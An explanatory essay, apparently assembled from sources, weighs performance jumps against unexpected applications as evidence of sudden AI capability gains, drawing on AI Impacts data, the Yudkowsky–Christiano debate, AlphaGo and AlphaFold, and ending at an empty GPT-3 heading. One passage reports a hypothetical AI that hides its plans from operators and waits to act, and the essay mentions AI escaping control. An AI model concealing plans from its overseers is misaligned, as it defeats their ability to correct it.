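# Performance jumps or unexpected applications: which is better evidence that sudden AI capability gains are coming

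## What a sudden gain is and what could be evidence of one

A sudden gain in AI capability is an increase in what AI systems can do that comes much faster than earlier progress gave reason to expect. Researchers disagree about whether the largest gains, which would take AI past human ability in most kinds of work, will come this way or in steps that people can watch and roughly predict. The answer affects how to prepare. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gradual gains would leave time to test weaker systems and involve governments, while sudden gains would require whatever makes the final systems safe to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. Because these preparations can't wait until the gains arrive, forecasters look for signs of a sudden gain in past progress.

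In November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*, published by the AI company Anthropic, reported that a new model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI systems real freelance projects. The other models with a score in the same table got between 17.9% and 21.3%. For a hypothetical comparison, suppose that in the same month land surveyors found that a different model, with ordinary scores, could reconcile contradictory property deeds from the nineteenth century, a job nobody had predicted AI would soon do. Which event should do more to raise a forecaster's probability of a large sudden gain in the next few years? That depends on exactly what happened in each case, and the usual terms for such events are imprecise.

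### Jumps, applications and first steps

A *discontinuity* is a result well above what the earlier trend on the same measure predicted. Its size is the number of years by which the result beat that trend. The research group AI Impacts, which has collected historical cases, gives an example in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. Today a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

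A *performance jump* is a discontinuity on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a rating, or any other numerical measure of what AI systems can do. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a small example from computer chess, a 2007 rise in programs' ratings worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.) The Remote Labor Index result may or may not be a performance jump. It shows a lead over other models in one table, and a forecaster would need earlier scores on the index and a defensible trend line through them to call it a discontinuity.

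A *new application* is a practical use of AI that was absent or useless before a given system and that forecasters had not named in advance. Both parts of this definition require judgment. In a September 2021 online argument that set off much of the present debate, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing code, was useful (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano agreed about the older assistant but said Codex was not useful yet either, though it was a far better demonstration. People who disagree about whether a tool has become useful will also disagree about when the application began.

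The last term is the *zero-to-one step*, a measure's first rise above zero. AI Impacts' example is the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from zero to one on the first day of production. That step is infinitely large when measured in years of past progress, but it is uninteresting because every measure that rises from zero has one. AI Impacts therefore separates these steps from discontinuities in an existing trend. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the 2021 exchange, similarly pointed out that every product that comes to market goes from no revenue to some revenue at some moment.

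New applications usually involve a zero-to-one step, but such a step can also happen without a new application. When a tenth company sells its first subscription to a chatbot much like the other nine, its revenue rises from zero but nothing new has become possible. A technology that starts high, meaning that its first version already scores well on something society cares about, is a harder case. AI Impacts doubted that AGI would start high. It argued that a new trait strong enough to transform the economy would also show up as a break in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That argument is reasonable where such a measure exists and someone is tracking it. AI Impacts acknowledged that its search might have missed breaks in very broad measures.

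### Three things people mean by "sudden"

A sudden gain can mean a *break from trend*, or discontinuity, which can be a single leap or the start of a steeper trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) gives the example of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any of them worked had risen slowly for decades when, in 1987, a new material took the record above 90 kelvin. Grace sees this as less a jump than a new rate of progress. The figures in the AI Impacts collection fit that reading, with the record rising by 0.41 kelvin a year beforehand and 5.7 afterwards.

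People also call a *fast but steady trend* sudden, although growth never departs from the trend. A quantity that triples every year is always exactly where the trend predicts. Yet it grows at least twice as much in the latest year as in all earlier years combined, so anyone who hasn't followed it for eighteen months will feel that the change was sudden.

*Surprise* is a fact about the observers, and either surprise or a break in the trend can occur without the other. The first intercontinental missile, tested in August 1957, cut the time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, a break equal to hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. But Grace points out that someone watching the trends could plausibly have forecast it. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and a missile that coasts most of the way across an ocean has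 to fly very fast to get there, so the record was bound to jump once rockets had the range. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by contrast, astonished many people, though Barnett estimates that it was only a year or two ahead of trend on a standard measure of text prediction.

If an AI advance surprised people because it broke a trend, their surprise gives forecasters a reason to think that trends in AI can break. It is weaker evidence of this if they had not been following the trend, because their surprise then reflects their lack of attention more than how AI progresses.

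### Where the dispute comes from

The argument in its present form began with *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay on a personal blog about how AI would go from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Writers on the subject call this transition takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by how long they last, with fast ones taking minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. Christiano instead used the order of events, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years.

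"Slow" in this sense is still very quick, as arithmetic in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output is about 100 and AI output triples every year. In the year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, total output goes from 200 to 400, its first doubling in one year. Four years before that year began, AI output was little more than 1, so the total was about 101. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the total also doubled over those four years, which just barely meets Christiano's condition. The two doublings together take five years, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

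AI Impacts applied this test to historical world output, looking for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since. Estimates of output that far back are rough, so these exceptions may not mean much.

Christiano expects AI systems to become gradually more useful in each field, eventually match human output, and then keep improving at a pace that people can estimate from earlier progress. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build than the invention itself, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a good deal. However, he told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

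Yudkowsky expects economic growth to continue much as usual until an AI past some threshold kills everyone. He thinks a precursor can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. A nuclear pile, for example, does very little just below the critical point and runs away just above it. He also argues that regulation would keep many useful systems off the market, so even real improvements might not raise economic output before then.

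### Evidence that comes early enough

World output is poor evidence for deciding between these two expectations because it changes so late. When Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on, Christiano suggested 10% growth in world output in a single year. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's world than his own. Christiano also said, however, that it might come too late to be helpful. The writer Gwern, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, made a similar complaint about perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. A low enough perplexity would show that a model had reached human level, but only once it had. Gwern compared this to learning from a revolver's click that the chamber was empty.

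A useful indicator must appear more often when a sudden gain lies ahead than when none does, and it must appear while there is still time to act. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky was right, forecasters should see AI leap to superhuman performance in many fields and some applications go straight from no value to enormous value. These are close to the two candidate signs, performance jumps and new applications. Yudkowsky would not commit to forecasting either, but he said it would hardly count against his view if the decisive technology at first made no great jump on existing tasks and instead generalised to tasks that few people were then paying attention to.

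The *Bayes factor* of an observation measures how strongly it supports one view over another. It is the probability of the observation on the first view divided by its probability on the second. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the view that a large sudden gain is coming and 80% to the view that progress will stay steady, which is odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a performance jump of a certain size has a 30% chance of occurring this year on the first view and a 10% chance on the second. If the jump occurs, its Bayes factor is 30/10, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and her 20% rises to about 43%. She thinks some new application has a 90% chance of appearing on the first view and a 60% chance on the second. Its appearance would have a Bayes factor of 1.5, which on its own would raise her 20% to only about 27%.

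A colleague might put the probability of the surveyors' discovery at 30% on the sudden view and 5% on the steady one, which gives a factor of 6, and so rank the two signs the other way round. The calculation doesn't include how impressive the event looks. Bayes' rule can't settle who is right, but it shows that the disagreement is about how often each kind of event would happen even if progress were steady.

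Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to using the method on each other. While they were comparing forecasts about a mathematics olympiad, Christiano worked out how much evidence eight such questions would provide if he gave each event a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 12%. The result would favour Christiano by a factor of 2 if none of the eight happened, and Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5 if one did. Each event that fails to happen favours the lower forecast by only 96 to 88, or about 1.09, while each one that does happen favours the higher forecast by a factor of 3. A year in which no such event happens is therefore weak evidence for steady progress, and substantial evidence would take many such years or many separate questions. The questions also have to be independent, so one model beating the trend on five similar tests does not count as five observations.

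Forecasters hold three positions on what counts as evidence. Some watch for performance jumps, because a jump has a size and is a smaller version of the gain they are worried about. Others watch for unexpected applications, because AI's effects in the world are what matter and no one knows in advance which score goes with which use. Still others credit only forecasts written down before the result, because afterwards a clever reader can make almost any history look smooth or jumpy.

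They disagree on four points. The first is whether usefulness can arrive all at once while scores climb steadily. The second is whether a forecaster may draw the trend after seeing the result it is meant to explain. The third is whether a new application reveals a new ability in the model or only a better way of drawing out an old one, with other prompts, more tools or more computing power. The fourth is whether scores or uses change first, and whether they do so early enough for anyone to act.

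## The case for jumps in measured performance

A forecaster who relies on measured performance can choose a measure in advance, write down what its past trend predicts, and later check the prediction. This is harder with unexpected applications because she can't list them beforehand. She can also measure a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, which lets her compare technologies as different as Go programs and bridges. She needs such comparisons to estimate how often progress breaks from its trend, because AI's own history is short.

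Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have assembled most of the historical evidence. In the 2021 podcast episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, the host, Filan, asked her how to weigh facts about AI against facts about other technologies. Grace answered that if someone claims AI will probably see a huge jump, the natural check is whether other things see huge jumps, and whether AI differs from them in a way that would make it more prone to them.

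Christiano and Barnett apply much the same standard to AI itself. In September 2021 Christiano continued the takeoff argument online with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI. He said that people can measure how well AI systems make further AI progress without human help, and that he expected this ability to improve continuously. A jump on that measure would be about as direct a warning of sudden gains as a forecaster could get. Barnett made a narrower claim, that GPT-3 was close to its trend, which left open how impressive the model was.

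### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a procedure that starts with picking a measure. A new cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. The choice depends a good deal on which figures people recorded. The researchers skip measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the amount of seltzer a grocery store delivers to Grace's street around the time her household discovers that the store has the cheapest seltzer.

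Next the researcher decides what the trend was before each new result. She treats it as a straight line or an exponential curve unless it is very clearly something else, and takes the average yearly rate between an early result and the latest one. If progress seems to have sped up, she waits for two fast results in a row before starting a new, steeper trend. The size of the jump is then

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value

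For an exponential trend, the logarithms of the values take the place of the values themselves.

In 1919, for example, Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Until then, ships had been the fastest way to cross. The record for a passenger ship's average speed rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 26.06 knots in late 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. The flight averaged 106 knots, nearly 80 knots above the record. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about 361 years from 1909. About ten of those years had passed by 1919, which leaves the 351 years that AI Impacts reports.

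The size of the jump, measured in years of progress, depends heavily on the shape of the trend. If ship speeds had been growing exponentially, at about 1.3% a year, going from 26 to 106 knots would have taken about 111 years, and the jump would shrink to 101 years. That is still just over the project's 100-year threshold for a *large* discontinuity. A *moderate* one is between 10 and 100 years.

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, it gives a jump of zero if a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once. This matters later for Go.

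The last step is to judge whether the jump is *robust*, meaning that the new result clearly departs from a clear earlier trend. By the formula, Columbus's second voyage was 1,465 years ahead of trend in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers did not count it as robust because there had been almost no earlier crossings to make a trend from. Two careful people could disagree about such a case, but they would be disagreeing about a specific point on a graph and could check the same data.

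### What the search found

By April 2020 the project had covered 37 trends, or 38 by its summary's count. Grace reported ten events that each produced a large, robust discontinuity and five that each produced a moderate, robust one. Another 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too noisy, short or sparse for this to be remarkable.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
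|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
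| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

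Large, robust jumps turned up in 32% of the trends and made up 1.4% of new data points. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps, asking for suggestions online and offering a bounty. To avoid this bias, *a prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in jumps, and sorted them by judgment after quick reading. Twelve of the 50 seemed to have had a big discontinuity. If a third of those survived a closer look, the share with a large, robust jump would be 8%. That one-third is a guess, so the true share could easily be 5% or 20%. Even so, large jumps do happen, though most technologies probably don't have one that anyone can clearly demonstrate.

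No single cause explains the ten events. Several involved a threshold on some other measure. Aeroplanes were getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, so that progress didn't affect the record for crossing it. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. Instead, the first flight across added sixteen years of improvement to the record at once. Nuclear weapons depended on a threshold too, the critical mass of material, but they also required newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money.

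Other jumps look more like somebody deciding to pay for an extreme result. The Paris Gun fired shells about 26 miles up, compared with a previous record of between 10 and 11 miles, but it carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds.

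The wider data fit this pattern. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures close to the product's main purpose, such as the cotton a worker can gin in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more, counting both robust and non-robust ones, while the six measures of product performance averaged 0.3. Six measures is a small sample, but the gap is wide, so forecasters have some reason to give less weight to a jump on an AI benchmark that hardly anyone was trying to improve.

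Jumps in the collection often coincided with changes in the growth rate, which is the best reason it offers to treat a jump as a warning of *further* fast progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a discontinuity of some kind. Fourteen of those 20 also had a matching change of pace, while at most one of the other 18 had any sharp change. After the Pyramid of Djoser, for example, four more pyramids broke the record within about a century.

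However, part of this link comes from the method. Because the researchers wait for two fast results before they accept a new trend, the first result on a much steeper slope will often count as a jump from the old trend. Grace called the link a quick observation that needed checking. It can still be useful even if it doesn't always hold. If a jump is often the first visible point on a faster trend, a forecaster who sees one should watch the next two or three results closely.

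### Measures that start at zero

AI Impacts leaves zero-to-one steps out of these counts because every measure that rises from zero has one. Such a step is equally likely whether progress is steady or sudden, so it isn't evidence for either view (its Bayes factor is 1).

The exclusion would still be unfair if it discarded the most important sudden changes. AI Impacts' defence is that an important new ability should also show up on some broader measure, and this works well for Atlantic crossings. The speed of non-stop flights across the ocean rose in a day from nothing to 106 knots. The project discards that step but still catches the event, because people had long recorded the fastest crossing by any means. The effect of the first undersea telegraph cable likewise shows up in the speed of messages, which had previously gone by ship, so no trend in cables is needed to see it.

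Penicillin supports this case less well. AI Impacts looked for its effect on syphilis and found no discontinuity in US cases or deaths. Among patients who took their treatment, penicillin may not have worked much better than the treatment before it. Its main advantage seems to have been that it was far less unpleasant, and Grace told Filan that many people had not even been turning up for the older treatment. A measure of the total burden of treatment might have shown this improvement, but the researchers found no ready figures for one. The evidence they could piece together suggested that treatment had already been improving very fast, so even a good measure might have shown no discontinuity.

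The exclusion is therefore fair for estimating how often established trends break, but it does not support the stronger claim that useful things rarely appear suddenly. In the earlier example, an AI system that could suddenly do the surveyors' job would produce a visible jump in records of the hours spent on each disputed deed, but this method would miss the event if no office had kept such records. AI Impacts says it would take the possibility of AGI starting high more seriously if someone found a technology that started high on an interesting measure without disturbing any broader one.

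### AlphaGo

The AI Impacts collection contains only two AI trends, and neither has a jump of even ten years. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, where the 2012 program AlexNet was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long. Go is the obvious missing case. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that describes recent Go programs, adjusted for their hardware, as a particularly important case to check.

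AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil and then, in March 2016, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo as a clear example of AI leaping ahead. Christiano checked this against the ratings in the conversation he and colleagues published. He first measured progress in *stones*, the extra pieces a weaker player gets as a handicap, where one stone is roughly one amateur rank. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The best programs in 2012 were strong amateurs, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones better, which is close to the trend.

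But AlphaGo's self-taught successor, which Christiano called AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones, and he estimated that it was perhaps six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky objected that someone might have chosen stones as the unit because they made the result look predictable. He said the obvious measure was the Elo rating, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. Christiano replied that his stones were really a fixed number of Elo points, then redid the calculation in Elo directly. The program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012, and the past rate of improvement was about 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule.

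He then subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware, and some more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. This left seven to nine years, although in a later edit he settled on ten as his best guess. His estimate roughly doubled during the argument, even though a small number would have suited him better. A discussion of how *surprising* AlphaGo was probably would not have ended that way, which is a point in favour of measured performance. Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, so AlphaGo, the most famous jump in AI, only just counts as one and is far smaller than the ten events in the table.

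Christiano attributes the jump to "extremely little investment" in Go before DeepMind took an interest. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) supports this explanation. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, and Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, 800 points of improvement would take four years.

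Someone who thinks AlphaGo was a real break can reply that the older methods had stalled. Programs at the time relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, and Brundage agrees that their progress on a popular Go server had slowed in the last few years before AlphaGo. The jump looks larger when compared with those slow years alone than with the whole period since 1980, because on the longer trend some of it was only catching up, which the formula does not count. Christiano used the long trend, which seems the better choice because a few slow years are weak evidence that the long-run rate has changed. AI Impacts also does not start a new trend on such a short run.

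There is better evidence that technique mattered as well as money. Even with its tree search switched off, AlphaGo outplayed every existing program that used tree search, so its neural networks were a new source of playing strength. A small team at Facebook also used neural networks to raise its program by two or three amateur ranks within a few months, when the usual pace was about one a year. That team did, however, have up to 64 graphics chips. The new method would probably have pushed Go programs above their trend without DeepMind, though less far and less quickly.

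Overall progress in Go was still gradual. Grace (2020) calculates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human.

### Jumps in spending and jumps in technology

In the comments under *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader argued that when developers get better results by putting more resources into a method with returns they can already predict, any discontinuity is in the spending. They put AlphaGo in that category but thought GPT-3 wasn't a jump even in spending. Another reader replied that several historical discontinuities in the AI Impacts collection also came from sudden investment. Both can be right, because a jump that comes from spending is no smaller, but a forecaster should draw different conclusions from it.

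If a jump came from a new idea, it is evidence that ideas in the field can produce large gains without much warning, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears. A jump that came from a bigger budget mostly shows that spending in the field had been low enough to leave room for an expensive project. Budgets can be tracked, and a field that already spends heavily has less room for another such increase.

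The reader who drew the distinction tried to estimate how far ahead a secret project could get, imagining that the United States had been running an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years and finished it tomorrow. It would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest ordinary projects, which then cost about $100 million. But the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing so fast that the secret project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, which AI Impacts would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. If ordinary projects cost $10 billion each, the secret project would be only 100 times bigger and, at the same growth rate, about two years ahead.

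This argument is reassuring only about jumps measured in years of past progress. When a field is moving quickly, two years of progress can be an enormous change, and the graph would do little to reassure a government that discovered a rival had a two-year lead. The argument also relies on extra money buying only the progress that the trend predicts. The telegraph, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb all needed money too, but in each case the money produced a new kind of technology.

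In his discussion with colleagues, Christiano distinguished innovations from industries. He argued that innovations can leap, but they usually start small and don't have big effects until many people work on them, and by then they improve more predictably. He thought deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was already an industry of this kind. Even the Manhattan Project, which he regarded as close to the limit of what is plausible, came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

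The comparison with other technologies did not persuade Yudkowsky, because he expects AGI to be unlike them. He said he would not be so much more worried about AGI if he thought it would be like coal or nuclear weapons. His position is coherent, and examples such as bridges and cotton gins can't refute it. But the historical jumps can't count as evidence for him either, since on his view they are the wrong kind of case. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had offered no short-term prediction about how AI would start to look different.

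### Which measure has to jump

Another objection is that the method tracks too few measures of performance. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* argued that no single task matters, and that a break from the trend on any "strategically significant" dimension would be enough. A language model could be exactly on trend in predicting text but far above trend in reasoning or writing code. The commenter did not think GPT-3 had done this, but thought jumps could happen more easily than the discussion had assumed.

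The historical cases partly support this. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but Grace found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. It was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. A forecaster who plotted only explosive power per dollar, or only delivery times for long messages, would have seen nothing unusual. Smooth progress on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that every important ability is improving smoothly.

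However, the objection also makes each jump less informative, because it allows a jump on any measure to count. Suppose that 1.4% of new results are large, robust jumps, as in the AI Impacts data, even when nothing special is happening. If a forecaster follows 50 independent measures, each with one new result this year, her chance of seeing at least one jump is about 51%. Seeing one would give a Bayes factor of only about 2, even for a theory on which such a jump was certain. If she had named a single measure in advance and it jumped, the factor could be as high as 71. These numbers are only illustrative, since real benchmarks are not independent and 1.4% is probably too high for ordinary trends.

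The sensible compromise is to fix in advance a short list of measures on which a jump would be alarming. A commenter in the same thread suggested how to choose them, saying that a jump in diagnosing cancer seemed unconcerning but a jump in predicting geopolitics seemed more worrying. Christiano's measure, how well AI systems can advance AI research without human help, should be at the top of the list. It is close to the gain that he and Yudkowsky are arguing about, and developers have strong reasons to work on it. If the historical pattern holds, their work makes a jump there less likely than on a neglected benchmark, and stronger evidence if it happens.

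## The case for applications nobody expected

A forecaster can follow well-chosen measures for years and still not know when AI will be able to do the particular thing she is worried about. People who give most weight to unexpected applications start from this problem. They accept that many measures improve smoothly, but they think nobody knows beforehand which point on a smooth curve corresponds to which practical use, so an important use can arrive while the curve looks ordinary. Yudkowsky and Gwern both think this. Astral Codex Ten summarizes Yudkowsky as saying that progress may look gradual afterwards, once people know what to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time on the measures they cared about.

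On this view, if practical abilities have repeatedly appeared at points in AI's progress that no one predicted, then the ability to run AI research without people, or to escape human control, may appear in the same way. The argument holds only if gradual improvements in the technology sometimes have sudden effects, and if forecasters can't predict the timing of those effects from the measures they already have.

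### Nearly all the technology, hardly any of the effect

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their exchange on Christiano's inference that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much. Yudkowsky accepts that there is always a slightly worse precursor, though it may come only an hour earlier. He denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect.

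He sees several ways the connection can break. A system may contain 19 of the 20 ideas it needs and still perform far less than 95% as well. He says AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. A small difference in ability can also change what is worth doing. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would do best to wait, while one that could hide all of them might act. A large improvement in ability, meanwhile, can have almost no effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay. Small differences can also affect funding, because a slightly worse system's results may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a bigger version.

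Yudkowsky's most frequent example is chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful and so should find the useful versions early. Yudkowsky replied that a small addition to a brain evidently can open up many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right, but it doesn't show that developers looking for useful systems would miss the intermediate ones.

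Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a company that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and ended up a tenth as valuable, or of a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker because customers crowd onto the leading shop or currency, which can leave a close rival with almost nothing even if its technology is nearly as good. He acknowledged that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest product.

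This shows, as Yudkowsky intended, that Christiano's inference isn't logically valid. But a forecaster also needs to know how often such breaks happen and whether anyone could have predicted them.

### The Wright Flyer and the first nuclear pile

The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but Yudkowsky points out that none of them was a version that flew 80% slower. Their earlier gliders flew, but had no engine to keep them up. Powered flight began abruptly, but aircraft took another sixteen years to beat ships across the Atlantic. That gradual growth in its effects is closer to Christiano's picture, in which innovations start small.

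The nuclear pile is the better example. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.999 and rises by about as much if it is 1.001. Builders can move the factor from one value to the other by adding a little more material, so a gradual change in the technology produces an enormous change in the effect.

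However, the physicists at Chicago knew that the change would come at exactly 1 and could measure how close they were, so the pile is a poor example of an effect whose timing nobody could predict. There was also some warning of what followed, since the pile went critical in December 1942 and the first bombs came in 1945. The argument for watching applications depends mostly on the fact that AI has no agreed threshold like this.

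Yudkowsky also concluded from these two cases that heavy spending on AI in general would not rule out a surprise from some neglected part of it. The Flyer took a tiny share of all spending on transport, and the pile a tiny share of all military research. That is true, but almost any invention will look neglected if its field is defined narrowly enough. Hardly anyone was working seriously on aeroplanes in 1903, but plenty of people were working on flight if balloons and airships count.

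### AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2

Protein structure is a better test, because scientists have measured progress independently since 1994 and the practical use is easy to describe. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years the organisers of the CASP contest give out chains whose shapes nobody has published yet, then compare the entries with the experimental shapes. The usual score runs from 0 to 100 and averages the percentages of the protein that a model places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right position (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains roughly what the scores mean. A model at 20 is largely random, one at 50 has the right overall shape, one above 80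 has most details right, and one above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

DeepMind first entered AlphaFold in a contest for predicting protein structures in 2018. That year the best models' scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60, although *AlphaFold2 for protein structure prediction* (2024) puts AlphaFold's own score below 60. AlphaFold won, but it had the best model for only about a third of the proteins. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to judge the next contest, call AlphaFold's 2018 performance "more incremental than transformational". In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. According to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), predictions had rarely passed 90 before that contest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still calls the result a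 qualitative step forward.

Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaFold 2, unlike AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. The clearest evidence comes from X-ray crystallography. A detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays but loses their phases, which researchers need to work out the structure. They can recover the phases through molecular replacement, which requires a closely similar structure as a first guess. Lupas's group had X-ray data on a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade. With AlphaFold 2's model, which scored about 80, they solved it readily. The next-best models scored about 55, and the group judged them poor templates.

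In *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022) used AlphaFold 2's models to solve 31 of the 34 crystal structures they tried and partly solve two more. They also report that the 2020 contest was the first in which entrants' models helped solve the target structures, so AlphaFold's 2018 entries had not been good enough. *AlphaFold two years on* describes later successes in cases where every first guess taken from a known structure had failed. The models made a difficult step much easier, though molecular replacement still needs experimental X-ray data.

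The case supports the precursor argument well, but it is much weaker evidence that useful applications come as a surprise. McCoy and colleagues note that the contest had scored models on their usefulness for molecular replacement since 2006, with steady progress in each round, and that other researchers had already used a predicted model to solve a new structure in 2018. This use of AlphaFold 2 therefore does not meet the definition of a new application, because specialists had already identified the use, measured it and made it work at least once. McCoy and colleagues also say that several of the 2020 models, not only AlphaFold 2's, worked on the membrane protein. If so, the difference between useless and useful models was less sharp than Lupas's group suggests.

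Only the date of the protein-folding breakthrough was unexpected. Since early 2019, forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus had given such a breakthrough a more than 80% chance of happening by 2031, on a definition so strict that AlphaFold 2 technically did not meet it.

The scores support both sides. For hard proteins, entries in the first contest scored about 20, which is essentially random, and the best models had reached about 40 by 2016. By the AI Impacts formula, a score of 60 in 2018 was about 20 years ahead of trend, and a score of 80 in 2020 was about 10 years ahead of a trend that includes the 2018 result. These inputs are very rough, but they put the larger jump in 2018, when the practical gain was small, and the smaller jump in 2020, when it was large. This is evidence against using the size of a jump to judge its importance. The 2018 jump was still useful evidence,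 because a forecaster who had taken it as a sign of faster progress would have been right.

### GPT-3 and the Penn Treebank

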